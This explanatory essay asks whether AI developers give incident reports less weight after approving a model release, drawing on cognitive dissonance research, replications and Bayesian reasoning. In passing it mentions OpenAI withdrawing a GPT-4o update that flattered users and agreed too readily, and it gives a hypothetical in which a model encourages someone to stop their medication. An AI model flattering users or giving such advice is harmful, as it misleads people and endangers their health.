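# Do AI developers discount incident reports after they have approved a release?

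## Release decisions, incident reports and cognitive dissonance

AI companies often release new models and updates, and users, employees and outsiders then report problems with them. The people who judge those reports may have approved the release themselves, or may work closely with those who did. Cognitive dissonance theory, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957, gives a reason to worry that they will discount the reports, meaning give them less weight than their content warrants. Festinger described cognitive dissonance as the discomfort a person feels when holding two conflicting thoughts, such as "I approved this" and "this is harmful". Discounting the report is one way to ease that discomfort.

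People can discount incident reports in this way in good faith, because they believe the lower rating. A developer with good monitoring, honest employees and a quick way to withdraw a model could therefore still leave a harmful model in place for too long.

### How an update gets approved

In May 2025, OpenAI described its release process after withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, staff test many small training adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate model, which must pass several kinds of check.

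In offline evaluations, staff test the candidate model on prepared questions in math, coding and conversation, and use the scores to estimate how useful people will find it. Experienced model designers also spend a lot of time talking to it, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to catch what the automated tests miss.

OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a launch. In May 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release. For its most capable models, it also tests whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and does red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find its faults. Once a candidate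 model looks like an improvement, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use.

Somebody then has to make the release decision, which is the recorded approval to make the model available to users, all at once or in stages. For an ordinary update, it is hard to say who makes this decision. OpenAI wrote "we decided" about the GPT-4o launch without naming a person or body. It later promised to explicitly approve model behavior for each launch, and to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a launch.

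Responsibility is clearer for the gravest risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions, recommends what safeguards a model needs. When OpenAI updated the framework, it explained that the group can recommend approving deployment, doing more evaluation or strengthening protections. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. On paper, then, the leadership is responsible for a model that might help someone build a weapon, whereas the May 2025 account leaves open who is responsible for a change in ChatGPT's tone.

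These arrangements are changing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Approval may also come in more than one step. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage before external deployment, so some staff may have committed themselves to a model well before the public sees it.

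### What arrives after launch

An incident report is any account of a system causing harm or nearly doing so, whether from users, staff, monitoring tools or outsiders. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It lists these sources of incident reports: automated monitoring, employees who escalate concerns, users' support tickets and reporting forms, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on or off its platform.

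Incident reports provide different kinds of evidence depending on their source. An automated monitor can show how often a problem occurs, but only if somebody thought to look for it. A support ticket gives one person's account. An employee knows the system well but may also have opposed the launch, which gives colleagues an easy reason to dismiss the complaint. A journalist may report a single shocking conversation without knowing how typical it is.

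Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff then triage the event by deciding whether it counts as a safety incident, rating its severity and notifying the right teams. Response teams look for the cause, scope and impact, contain the damage and work on a longer-term fix. They may hold a retrospective "if needed". In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the teams monitoring its models in use pass what they learn back to the safety teams upstream.

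A team that receives an incident report can dismiss it. It can patch the model, for instance by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It can restrict the release by switching off a feature or limiting who has access. It can roll the release back to the earlier version, which took OpenAI around 24 hours for GPT-4o in April 2025. Or it can reopen the release decision and ask whether it would approve the model again given what it now knows.

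Dismissing an incident report, patching the model and rolling it back reflect differently on the people who approved the release. Dismissing the report leaves their judgment unquestioned, and patching the model concedes a defect but lets the approval stand. Rolling it back is in effect an admission that the model should not be in use. A team that wanted to protect its earlier judgment would tend to dismiss reports or patch the model, but so would a team that had good engineers and received many trivial reports.

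OpenAI has a written procedure for reopening a release decision. For models within its scope, the *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a documented justification of why the risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For those that fall under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to carrying out a new risk assessment and updating its report on the model if it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. A serious incident is one of its examples. The commitment is useful, but someone still has to judge whether the grounds are reasonable and the damage to the original case is material, and discounting incident reports would affect those judgments.

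### Festinger's theory

Festinger used the word "cognition" for anything a person knows or believes about the world, themselves or their own behavior. Two cognitions can be unrelated, consonant if one follows from the other, or dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one follows from the other. For example, "This update harms users" would ordinarily lead to "I did not approve it", so it is dissonant with "I approved it".

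Dissonance is unpleasant, which motivates people to reduce it. Festinger compared it to hunger, which leads people to look for food. He added that people avoid information likely to increase it. Later summaries such as *Cognitive dissonance theory* keep these main ideas, including the claim that more dissonance produces more pressure to reduce it.

The amount of dissonance depends on how important the thoughts are and how many of them conflict. Festinger described it as a function of the proportion D / (D + C), where D is the combined importance of the thoughts that conflict with a decision and C is the combined importance of those that support it.

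Suppose a reviewer's reasons for approving an update have a combined weight of 6, and a tester's doubt has a weight of 2. The doubt makes up 2/8, or 25%, of the total weight. A serious incident report of weight 4 raises the proportion against approval to 6/12, or 50%. The reviewer could lower it to 3/9, about 33%, by persuading herself that the report deserves a weight of only 1. If she instead found a new benefit of weight 3, it would fall to 6/15, or 40%.

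The same sum shows why discounting matters over time. Festinger thought that people would probably not reverse a decision to escape dissonance until more than half of the relevant thoughts went against it. Two reports like this one would take the reviewer past that point at full weight, but it would take five if she marked each down to 1 as it came in. The arithmetic illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict an actual number of reports, because nobody can measure these weights in a real person, and Festinger admitted that his definitions posed serious measurement problems.

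Festinger argued that a person in conflict before a decision looks for information fairly evenly, but after committing to one option tends to defend it. Every decision leaves some dissonance, because the rejected option had merits and the chosen one had faults. The dissonance is greater when the decision is important and the rejected option was nearly as attractive. Developers are therefore more likely to discount incident reports after a launch that went ahead despite a respected tester's doubts than after one that everybody welcomed.

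Festinger described several ways to reduce the discomfort. Translated into an incident process, they might read like this on a report:

| Way of reducing dissonance | What a reviewer might write |
|---|---|
| Reverse the decision | "Withdraw the update." |
| Deny having had a real choice | "The launch date was fixed before this reached us." |
| Deny that the evidence is valid | "The user provoked it." |
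| Make the two options look alike | "The old model did this too." |
| Add thoughts that support the decision | "The benefits outweigh it." |
| Make the matter less important | "This is one conversation among millions." |
| Discredit the person who disagrees | "This tester objects to every launch." |
| Find others who agree | "Two people on the launch team read it the same way." |

Any of these sentences may also be true, so readers can't tell from the wording alone that someone is discounting an incident report. The old model may well have behaved just as badly, and a reviewer who says so after checking is reporting a fact.

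In Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, beliefs mostly follow reality, so a person who sees green grass will struggle to believe it is another color. An ambiguous incident report is therefore easier to discount than a clear record of harm. Festinger also thought that dissonance could grow so large that a person stops resisting change, and may even seek out the unwelcome evidence to change sooner. Attempts to replicate the evidence for the theory have not always succeeded, so people may not behave as he described.

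### A hypothesis that can fail

For AI developers, the claim is that people who have approved a release give an incident report less weight than they would have given the same report before approving it.

Suppose a reviewer rates severity from 1 to 5. A week before approval, she reads a conversation in which the candidate model encourages someone to stop taking their medication, and she rates it 4. A week after approval, she reads a closely matching conversation. If she rates it 2, and has learned nothing new about how often this happens or how much harm it does, that is evidence for the hypothesis. If she and her colleagues keep rating the later conversation 4 across many such pairs, the hypothesis is wrong for that team.

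After launch, a team may have seen millions of ordinary conversations, and a reviewer who lowers her rating of a problem because it has proved very rare is reasoning well. If colleagues who took no part in the approval lower their ratings by as much as she does, fatigue or a heavier workload is a better explanation than commitment to the release.

Even if reviewers do mark incident reports down after approving a release, that would not prove that dissonance is the cause. They may do so because a rollback would cost the company money or damage their own careers. A prediction from Festinger's theory could separate the two explanations. He argued that people who act against their own opinion for a large reward, or under a serious threat, feel little dissonance because the reward or threat justifies the act. So if dissonance is the cause, reviewers who had private doubts but approved the release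 under light pressure should discount reports more than those whose managers left them no choice. If money or career is the cause, the reviewers with the most to lose from a rollback should discount reports the most.

Two other failures can look like discounting to an outsider. The first is overriding an objection before the decision, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it launched GPT-4o despite some testers' unease. That may have been bad judgment, but it happened before anyone had approved the release, so it doesn't show that approval changed how people weighed the evidence. The second is never receiving the report, because no monitoring covers the problem or because a complaint sits in a support queue. Better monitoring would help with this, but not with a reviewer who reads every report and gives it too little weight.

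### What writers on AI safety have said about bias

In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), cognitive scientists at Carleton University, review the literature on how human bias could undermine AI safety. They collected biases from existing lists, dropped those with weaker evidence or no clear bearing on AI, and discussed the rest under twenty headings, most of which include possible remedies and ideas for experiments. The paper reports no new data.

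The paper has no heading for cognitive dissonance. The closest topic it covers is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Its evidence includes a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 and could test as many other sets of three as they liked. Only 21% worked out that the numbers just had to ascend. The result shows how readily people fail to test a guess, but Wason's participants had not approved a release that they might want to defend.

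The avoidance of unwelcome information, which Roy-Stang and Davies call the ostrich effect, is closer still. They suggest that AI developers "might ignore signs" that a project is less safe than expected, which is a reasonable conjecture. They also state flatly that people cannot be trusted to shut down their own projects. That claim is much stronger, and they offer no observations of AI developers to support it.

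Some of their proposed remedies would suit an incident process well, such as having people with no personal involvement in the project assess it before launch, and keeping written records of the reasoning behind a decision for reviewers to consult later. They also call for field research inside AI companies and government agencies. Without it, the most direct evidence about how people treat bad news after making a choice comes from psychology experiments on other kinds of decision.

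## What experiments show about people who have already decided

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied what people do after a decision, usually by asking students to choose a gift, write an essay or invest imaginary money. A reviewer who reads an incident report after approving a model has to judge new evidence, can check it against data and ask colleagues, and may hurt strangers if she makes a mistake. None of the classic experiments put anyone in that position, so how closely an experiment's task resembles hers matters as much as the size of the effect.

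Researchers often give the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At d = 0.4, the average member of one group scores higher than about 66% of the other group.

### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm published an experiment in which 225 female students rated eight household products, such as a toaster and a desk lamp. Each woman then chose one of two products to keep, and later rated the products again. On average, the women rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower, especially when their first ratings of the two had been close. For about fifty years, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing creates dissonance, which people relieve by valuing what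 they picked more highly. They call Brehm's method the free-choice paradigm.

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the gap can also appear when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose a woman gives the toaster and the lamp 5 points each. Ratings are imprecise, and her true liking for each product is equally likely to be 4 or 6. She picks the one she really likes more, or either one if she likes them equally. Across the four possible combinations, her true liking averages 5.5 for the product she picks and 4.5 for the one she leaves. If her second ratings follow her true liking, they will show an average gap of one point that her first ratings did not, because her choice revealed a preference she already had.

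The same artifact could explain why Brehm saw more change after close choices. When a woman's first ratings are far apart, the experimenter learns little from her choice, so the artifact can produce less apparent change. Brehm's data therefore can't show whether people defend a difficult decision more strongly than an easy one. This matters for AI developers because Festinger's theory predicts that they will discount incident reports more after a contested launch.

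Researchers can correct for the artifact by comparing two groups. One group rates the items, chooses, and rates them again, while the other rates them twice and then chooses. Choosing can't cause a gap that appears before the choice, so if choosing has a real effect, the gap should be larger in the first group. With such controls, Chen and Risen found little or no sign that choosing changes preferences.

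Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showed that the mathematical proof behind this argument was incorrect as stated, but recovered a narrower form of its result. They also pointed out that the gap appears in experiments on blind choice, where people's choices can't reveal an existing preference because they don't know which item they are picking.

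Later evidence favors a real effect. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that had removed the artifact, with 2,191 participants in all. It estimated the effect at d = 0.40 (95% CI 0.32 to 0.49) and found no evidence that unpublished failures could account for it. The studies averaged only about 50 people each, so a large preregistered test would still be useful.

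Dissonance may not explain this change. Lee and Holyoak (2024) treat it as a kind of "coherence shift", in which people's judgments come to fit together better around a decision. They also link it to value refinement, in which people get a more exact sense of what each option is worth as they compare them. On that account, a woman who compares the toaster with the lamp learns something about her own tastes and feels no need to defend herself.

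Spending weeks studying a model for a launch review might likewise raise a reviewer's opinion of it. Her opinion could be better founded than an outsider's, but it could also make her too quick to blame a user when a complaint comes in. The free-choice experiments can't show which would happen, because the participants received no bad news about the product after choosing it.

### Arguing for what one does not believe

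Festinger and his colleague James Carlsmith tested his theory at Stanford University in 1959. They gave young men about an hour of tedious work, such as turning pegs on a board, and then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been enjoyable. The men paid $1 came to believe the lie, according to Space Daily's *Why did students paid one dollar to call a boring task enjoyable* (2026). The men, only 20 in each group, rated how enjoyable the task was on a scale from −5 to +5. The average was 1.35 for those paid $1, −0.05 for those paid $20, and −0.45 for a control group who told no lie.

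Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 justified the lie, but that a man who had lied for $1 could ease his discomfort by deciding that the task had been fairly enjoyable. Psychologists call this kind of experiment induced compliance. Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. They either told students to write an essay against their own opinion, or asked them to and reminded them that they were free to refuse. According to the theory, students who feel free to refuse should change their opinion more.

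Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this so far, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment in which Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked students to argue for banning alcohol on campus. Croyle and Cooper had only 10 people in each group and reported a very large effect, d = 2.40. Vaidis and colleagues registered their design and main analyses before collecting data, and recruited more than twice as many students as they needed to detect a much smaller effect of 0.20.

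In most laboratories, the students read that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments on both sides. One group had to write only arguments in favor. A second group received the same instructions, but the experimenter reminded them that taking part was "completely voluntary", and they signed a form saying they understood this. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for future committees to consider. The students had up to five minutes to write and then rated their agreement with the fee increase from 1 to 9.

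| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Agreement with the policy afterwards (1–9) | Average change from before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to do so | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students who received the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their opinion of the fee increase (d = −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04). The study would very likely have detected an effect near the 0.5 to 0.8 found in earlier meta-analyses. Students who argued for the increase by choice did end up more favorable to it than those who wrote about something else (d = 0.26). Results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

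Students who had argued for higher fees shifted by only one point and still firmly opposed them, averaging 2.6 out of 9. Students who had written about other policies shifted about half as much, so the arguing itself accounts for roughly half a point.

In the Association for Psychological Science article *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said that this effect of the essay tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. The evidence on discomfort fits the theory less well. Students who argued for the fee increase felt more conflicted than those who wrote about other policies (d = 0.58) and somewhat more uncomfortable (d = 0.22). But among the students who argued freely, those who reported more discomfort or conflict favored the policy less afterwards. If discomfort drives people to change their minds, they should have favored it more. Perhaps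 those who had already changed their minds no longer remembered feeling uncomfortable. Vaidis and colleagues had not designed the study to test this, and they advise caution.

A simpler explanation is that the students persuaded themselves. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for a fee increase may find a few of them convincing, whether or not she was free to refuse the task.

#### The dispute over the replication

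Defenders of the theory have focused on the students who were told to write. On average, these students rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, and the psychologists Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued in a 2024 commentary that this was too high. If the students felt fairly free, they would have experienced dissonance too, and the two groups should have ended up with similar opinions.

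Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalyzed the data using students' own ratings of how free they had felt instead of the groups the experimenters had assigned. Among students who argued for the policy, only those who said they had felt free moved toward it, as Festinger's theory would predict.

Vaidis and colleagues replied later that year. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which the "low-choice" group had felt even freer than theirs. Researchers had still read those studies' results as support for the theory. They also noted that something else could explain the correlation Pauer and colleagues had found. For example, a student with strong views about fees might both feel less free when writing against those views and be harder to persuade. Among students who wrote about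 other policies, those who felt freer became less favorable to the fee increase, which the theory does not obviously explain.

Sleegers and colleagues then reviewed the older literature and found 104 studies of the same type. The median study had 13.5 people in each group and the largest had 70. A study would need 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, which is typical for social psychology. None of the 104 studies was preregistered. Small studies can produce a long run of positive results if researchers leave the failures unpublished, so the number of experiments is weak evidence of an effect.

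In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones ask why anyone would choose to replicate a 1983 paper in which only one of two experiments had shown the predicted change. They also point to thousands of other results consistent with cognitive dissonance theory. Their question about the 1983 paper is fair but also awkward for the theory's defenders, because that paper used a standard version of their most popular method. Sleegers and colleagues say the theory's supporters need to specify when the effect should occur and then test it with adequate samples. They do not claim to have disproved the theory.

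#### What this means for someone who signs off a release

A reviewer who has doubts about a model but helps to write the case for releasing it is doing a task much like the students'. The replication suggests that writing the case could move her opinion a little in the model's favor, whether she volunteered or her manager told her to do it. The effect could apply to whoever drafts the document as well as whoever signs it. She would probably spend weeks on it, compared with the students' five minutes, which might strengthen the effect, but the replication did not test this. It also did not test how much weight the students would give to new evidence against higher fees.

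The largest study of the effect of choice found that having a choice made no difference to people's opinions about tuition fees. If a team compares reviewers who approved a release freely with those whose managers left them no choice, and finds no difference, it will therefore have learned very little about whether its reviewers discount reports.

### The flying saucer group

Many people know cognitive dissonance from *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

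When no saucers came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now telephoned reporters and tried to win converts. The three psychologists concluded that deeply committed believers who support one another may hold a belief more strongly after events refute it. If that were generally true, an incident report could make the people who approved a release more confident in it.

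The case is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly opened archives to argue that the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two most important followers, had issued two press releases about the flood and lost a university job after trying to convert student patients. Kelly found that the group broke up soon after the prediction failed, and that Martin recanted.

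He also found that the researchers had interfered by inventing psychic messages and getting involved in a child welfare investigation concerning the Laugheads. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the events. The researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. No one can tell how the other members would have behaved without them.

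Later studies of failed prophecies mostly did not find that believers tried harder to win converts. In 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal group that did not seek converts after its prophecy failed. A 1983 study by Robert Balch and colleagues found that a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced the group's efforts to recruit.

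Some scholars of religion nevertheless think that groups commonly survive failed prophecies. Kelly (2023) disputes this in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, partly because researchers looking back can find surviving groups more easily than extinct ones. He also examined five groups that an influential review had listed as survivors. Two had fallen apart at once, a third had lost many members, and nobody could verify what became of a fourth.

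Aaron Gulyas, a historian who studies belief in UFOs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on winning converts seemed narrow. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to flying saucers after 1954, and Martin later suggested that the promised rescue might have meant a spiritual uplifting. Kelly answers that the book made a claim about this particular prophecy, so a general belief in UFOs doesn't count. Gulyas accepts that the study had ethical problems but doubts that they seriously weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance.

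The Harmon-Joneses make a similar defense. They point out that Festinger and his coauthors set five conditions for beliefs to grow stronger and never said that this would always happen or last. They also cite a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, who gave Christians an article stating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who believed the article was genuine later expressed stronger faith in his divinity. But one experiment on religious faith is weak evidence for a claim about incident reports, and the 1954 case can no longer support it.

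Kelly and Gulyas largely agree that Martin and the Laugheads gave up the specific prediction but kept the wider belief. People at an AI company might likewise admit after a bad incident that one update was faulty, yet keep full confidence in the tests it passed. This is only an analogy, but it fits the record better than one based on believers who became more committed.

### Choosing which evidence to read

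To test Festinger's claim that people avoid unwelcome information, researchers let participants choose among articles that support or challenge an opinion they hold or a decision they have made. In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (2009), William Hart and colleagues pooled 91 such studies with nearly 8,000 participants and found a small to moderate preference for supporting information (d = 0.36).

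The preference was stronger when the opinion was tied to people's values or they held it with conviction, and weaker when they were already confident of being right. It reversed when the unwelcome information would help them reach a current goal. A reviewer whose job is to find out what went wrong may therefore look for bad news, while one whose job is to keep a product running may avoid it.

Unlike these articles, an incident report reaches the reviewer whether or not she wants it, but she still has to decide what to look up next. She might search the logs for similar conversations, which could show that the problem is common, or check the user's history for signs of provocation. Both are reasonable, but if she checks only the user's history, she may reach a comfortable conclusion even if she reads every document correctly.

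Reviewers usually work in groups, and agreement within a group can strengthen the preference for supporting information. In *Biased Information Search in Group Decision Making* (2000), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had participants make a preliminary decision about a business case individually. The researchers then placed them in groups, some unanimous and some with a dissenting minority, and let each group choose more articles to read. The more members had favored the same option, the more strongly the group preferred articles supporting it. A large enough minority could largely remove the bias.

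This is close to the situation of a launch team after approval, when the members have often reached agreement and colleagues who objected may have moved on to other work. However, the experiment used temporary groups that made only preliminary decisions. It measured which articles people asked for, not how they would have weighed a damaging article that someone handed to them.

People may prefer supporting information for reasons other than wanting to feel right. They tend to judge a source as more reliable when it agrees with what they already know, which can be sensible. A reviewer who has seen a thousand good test results has some reason to doubt one strange complaint, but her doubt becomes a problem if she uses it as a reason not to investigate.

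### Putting more money into a failing choice

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the American organizational psychologist Barry Staw studied how people respond to bad news about a decision they made themselves. He asked 240 business students to act as a financial executive at an imaginary company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division should receive $10 million for research and development. The other half read that another executive had already made that choice. The students then saw several years of results showing that the chosen division had either improved or declined. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

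Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen the division decline gave it about $13 million of the new money. In the other three conditions, students gave the chosen division less than $10 million on average. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people responsible for a bad decision invest more in the hope of proving it right. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

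Later results have been mixed. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found little evidence of the effect in seven comparisons with 365 people (*Escalation Bias: Does It Extend to Marketing?*, 1993). Dustin Sleesman and colleagues reviewed three decades of research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012) and found that people responsible for the first decision escalated more on average. The effect is probably real, but its size depends a good deal on the task.

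The way Staw formed his groups also makes it hard to separate the effect of responsibility from students' prior preferences. Students who chose a division presumably preferred it, whereas many of those who inherited somebody else's choice would have picked the other one. Suppose that after a decline every student gives $13 million to the division she prefers and $7 million to the other, whoever made the first choice. Students who chose for themselves will give the chosen division $13 million, and those who inherited the choice will give it an average of $10 million if half of them disagree with it. The $3 million difference would come entirely from prior preferences, even though it would look like an effect of responsibility.

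Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues tested this explanation in *Preference-Based Escalation* (2009). Once they took participants' preferences into account, the effect of responsibility disappeared. People still put money into a failing option, but because they had liked it from the start. A colleague who admired the model and had no part in approving it might therefore be as reluctant to withdraw it as the person who approved it.

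The same problem would affect any comparison between people who approved a release and people who did not. Those who approved it probably thought better of the model beforehand, so they might rate an incident report as less serious than their colleagues do even if the approval had no effect on them. Comparing the same people's ratings before and after the decision is more informative. Vaidis and colleagues measured students' opinions of tuition fees before asking them to write for the same reason.

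Of the classic experiments, Staw's comes closest to a release decision because it includes both personal responsibility and evidence of failure. But it didn't measure how the students judged that evidence. Staw recorded where they put their money, and they may have discounted the poor results or just hoped that more funding would improve them. Similarly, an AI company that spends another month patching a faulty model may not have discounted the incident reports at all. Later experiments on managers of launched products come closer to a release, but they concerned sales and investment rather than harm to users.

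### How much survives

The experiments support a fairly modest set of effects, and none of those effects clearly requires dissonance.

| Finding | Size and standing | Possible explanation without dissonance |
|---|---|---|
| People come to prefer what they chose | d = 0.40 across 43 corrected studies; well supported | Comparing the options clarifies what they are worth |
| People move toward a position they have argued for | d = 0.26 in one very large study | They persuade themselves |
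| They move further if they felt free to refuse | No effect in the same study; still disputed | None needed if the effect is absent |
| People prefer to read supporting information | d = 0.36 across 91 studies; well supported, but can reverse | They find it more reliable |
| People responsible for a failing choice invest more in it | Supported on average; varies with the task | They preferred it from the start |
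| Believers grow more certain after a failed prophecy | The original case is unreliable | None needed in most later cases |

Effects of this size could matter when a team uses a cutoff to decide which reports to send to senior staff, even though they would not make a competent reviewer ignore an obvious disaster. Suppose that severity ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the team sends up every report rated 4 or more. Out of 1,000 reports, 159 would reach the cutoff. If approving the release lowered every rating by 0.3, only 97 would, a fall of 39%. A shift too small to notice in any single rating could therefore keep many serious reports from senior staff. The 0.3 comes from experiments on other tasks, so this example is an illustration, not a forecast.

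The cause of such a shift would determine whose ratings to worry about. If people discount reports to protect a decision they feel responsible for, the risk is greatest among those who approved the release. If they have talked themselves into a favorable view, the risk extends to the staff who wrote the case for launch. If they liked the model from the beginning, it extends to enthusiastic colleagues who had no formal role. The experiments support self-persuasion and prior preference more than Festinger's account, so a reviewer who did not approve the release may still be biased.

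## How to tell discounting from reasonable doubt

A reviewer who rejects an incident report may be protecting her earlier decision, or she may have good reason to think the report is wrong. To judge whether she discounted the report, one has to separate what she believed before reading it from how much weight she gave it.

### Weighing a report with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest when written in odds:

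odds of a serious fault after the report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the release has a serious fault than if it has none. A ratio of 1 means the report is no evidence either way.

Suppose good testing has left a 5% chance of a serious fault, or odds of 1 to 19. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 19, or 17%, so the reviewer is right to think the release is probably sound. But two more independent reports of the same strength raise the odds to 64 to 19, or 77%. If she gives each of the three reports a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, she ends at 15%. She may feel that she has taken the reports seriously, because her estimate has tripled.

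| Probability of a serious fault before the reports | Weight given to each report | After one report | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 17% | 77% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 7% | 15% |
| 1% | 4 | 4% | 39% |
| 16% | 1.5 | 22% | 39% |

The reviewer who started at 1% was very confident in the model but gave all three reports their full weight, while the one who started at 16% had more doubts but discounted all three. Both end at 39%, so the sign of bias is the weight each gave the reports.

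*The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) makes the same point about political disputes. Kahan imagines six people reading a study whose findings they all consider three times more probable if humans are the main cause of global warming. One of them raises her estimate that humans are the main cause from 33% to 60% and changes sides. Another goes from 1% to 3% and still rejects the idea, but she isn't biased. Two of the six had already read the study and allowed for it, so they are right not to change their estimates when they read it again.

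A reviewer may likewise have known about a fault when she approved the model. If she allowed for it then, she learns little from a complaint about it now. Anyone who wants to check this can look for the fault in the launch documents.

To estimate a likelihood ratio, a reviewer needs to know how often faulty and sound releases would each lead to such a report. With millions of users, even a sound model will attract some alarming complaints. Suppose that a sound release would bring about 10 complaints of a certain kind each week and a faulty one about 40. If 12 arrive in a week, the team has strong evidence that the release is sound, although a reviewer who read only one of them might have suspected a fault. Someone who dismisses a complaint with "we always get a few of these" may therefore be right, provided that somebody has counted how many usually arrive.

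People also give strong evidence too little weight when they have nothing to defend. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people a card from one of two decks and asked how likely it was to have come from each. They overreacted to evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and underreacted to stronger evidence. According to the curve fitted to their answers, people treat a ratio of 4 as if it were about 3.1. Three reports with a ratio of 4 would then raise a reviewer's estimate from 5% to 61% instead of 77%. A reviewer who treats a ratio of 4 as 3 may therefore just be making a common error, but treating it as 1.5 calls for some further explanation.

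### When reports are not independent

A reviewer can multiply the ratios only if the reports are independent. If three users post the same screenshot, the second and third posts add no evidence, and the probability of a serious fault stays at 17%.

Most cases lie in between. Suppose a newspaper covers the first complaint and thousands of readers try to get the same answer from the model. More complaints are now likely even if the release has no serious fault, so the second and third might have a ratio of only 1.5 each. The combined ratio is 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, which gives a probability of 32%. A ratio of 1.5 is correct here, though it would be discounting if the complaints were independent. A reviewer who gives this reason should be able to name the common source.

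Favorable test results can overlap in the same way. If one team wrote a thousand test questions, the questions probably all share that team's blind spots, so a thousand passes are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent results.

People may be more likely to see two pieces of news as repeating the same information when the news is bad. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) gave participants an IQ test and then two signals about whether they had scored in the top half. The second signal was sometimes just a copy of the first. People who saw two favorable signals thought them about 4 percentage points more likely to be independent than people who saw two unfavorable ones did. The difference disappeared when the signals were about something unrelated to the participants' intelligence. Even in the IQ case, the difference was too small to significantly affect participants'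 final beliefs about their scores, so it is weak evidence that a launch team would have a large bias.

### Other reasons why a team may do too little

A company can fail to act on a serious report for reasons unrelated to how anyone weighed it. Most of these reasons leave a different trace in the records than discounting does.

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The report never reached the person who decides | No sign in the logs that she received or opened it |
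| Too much work | Less time per report and more dismissals as the queue grows, whichever model is involved and whoever reviews it |
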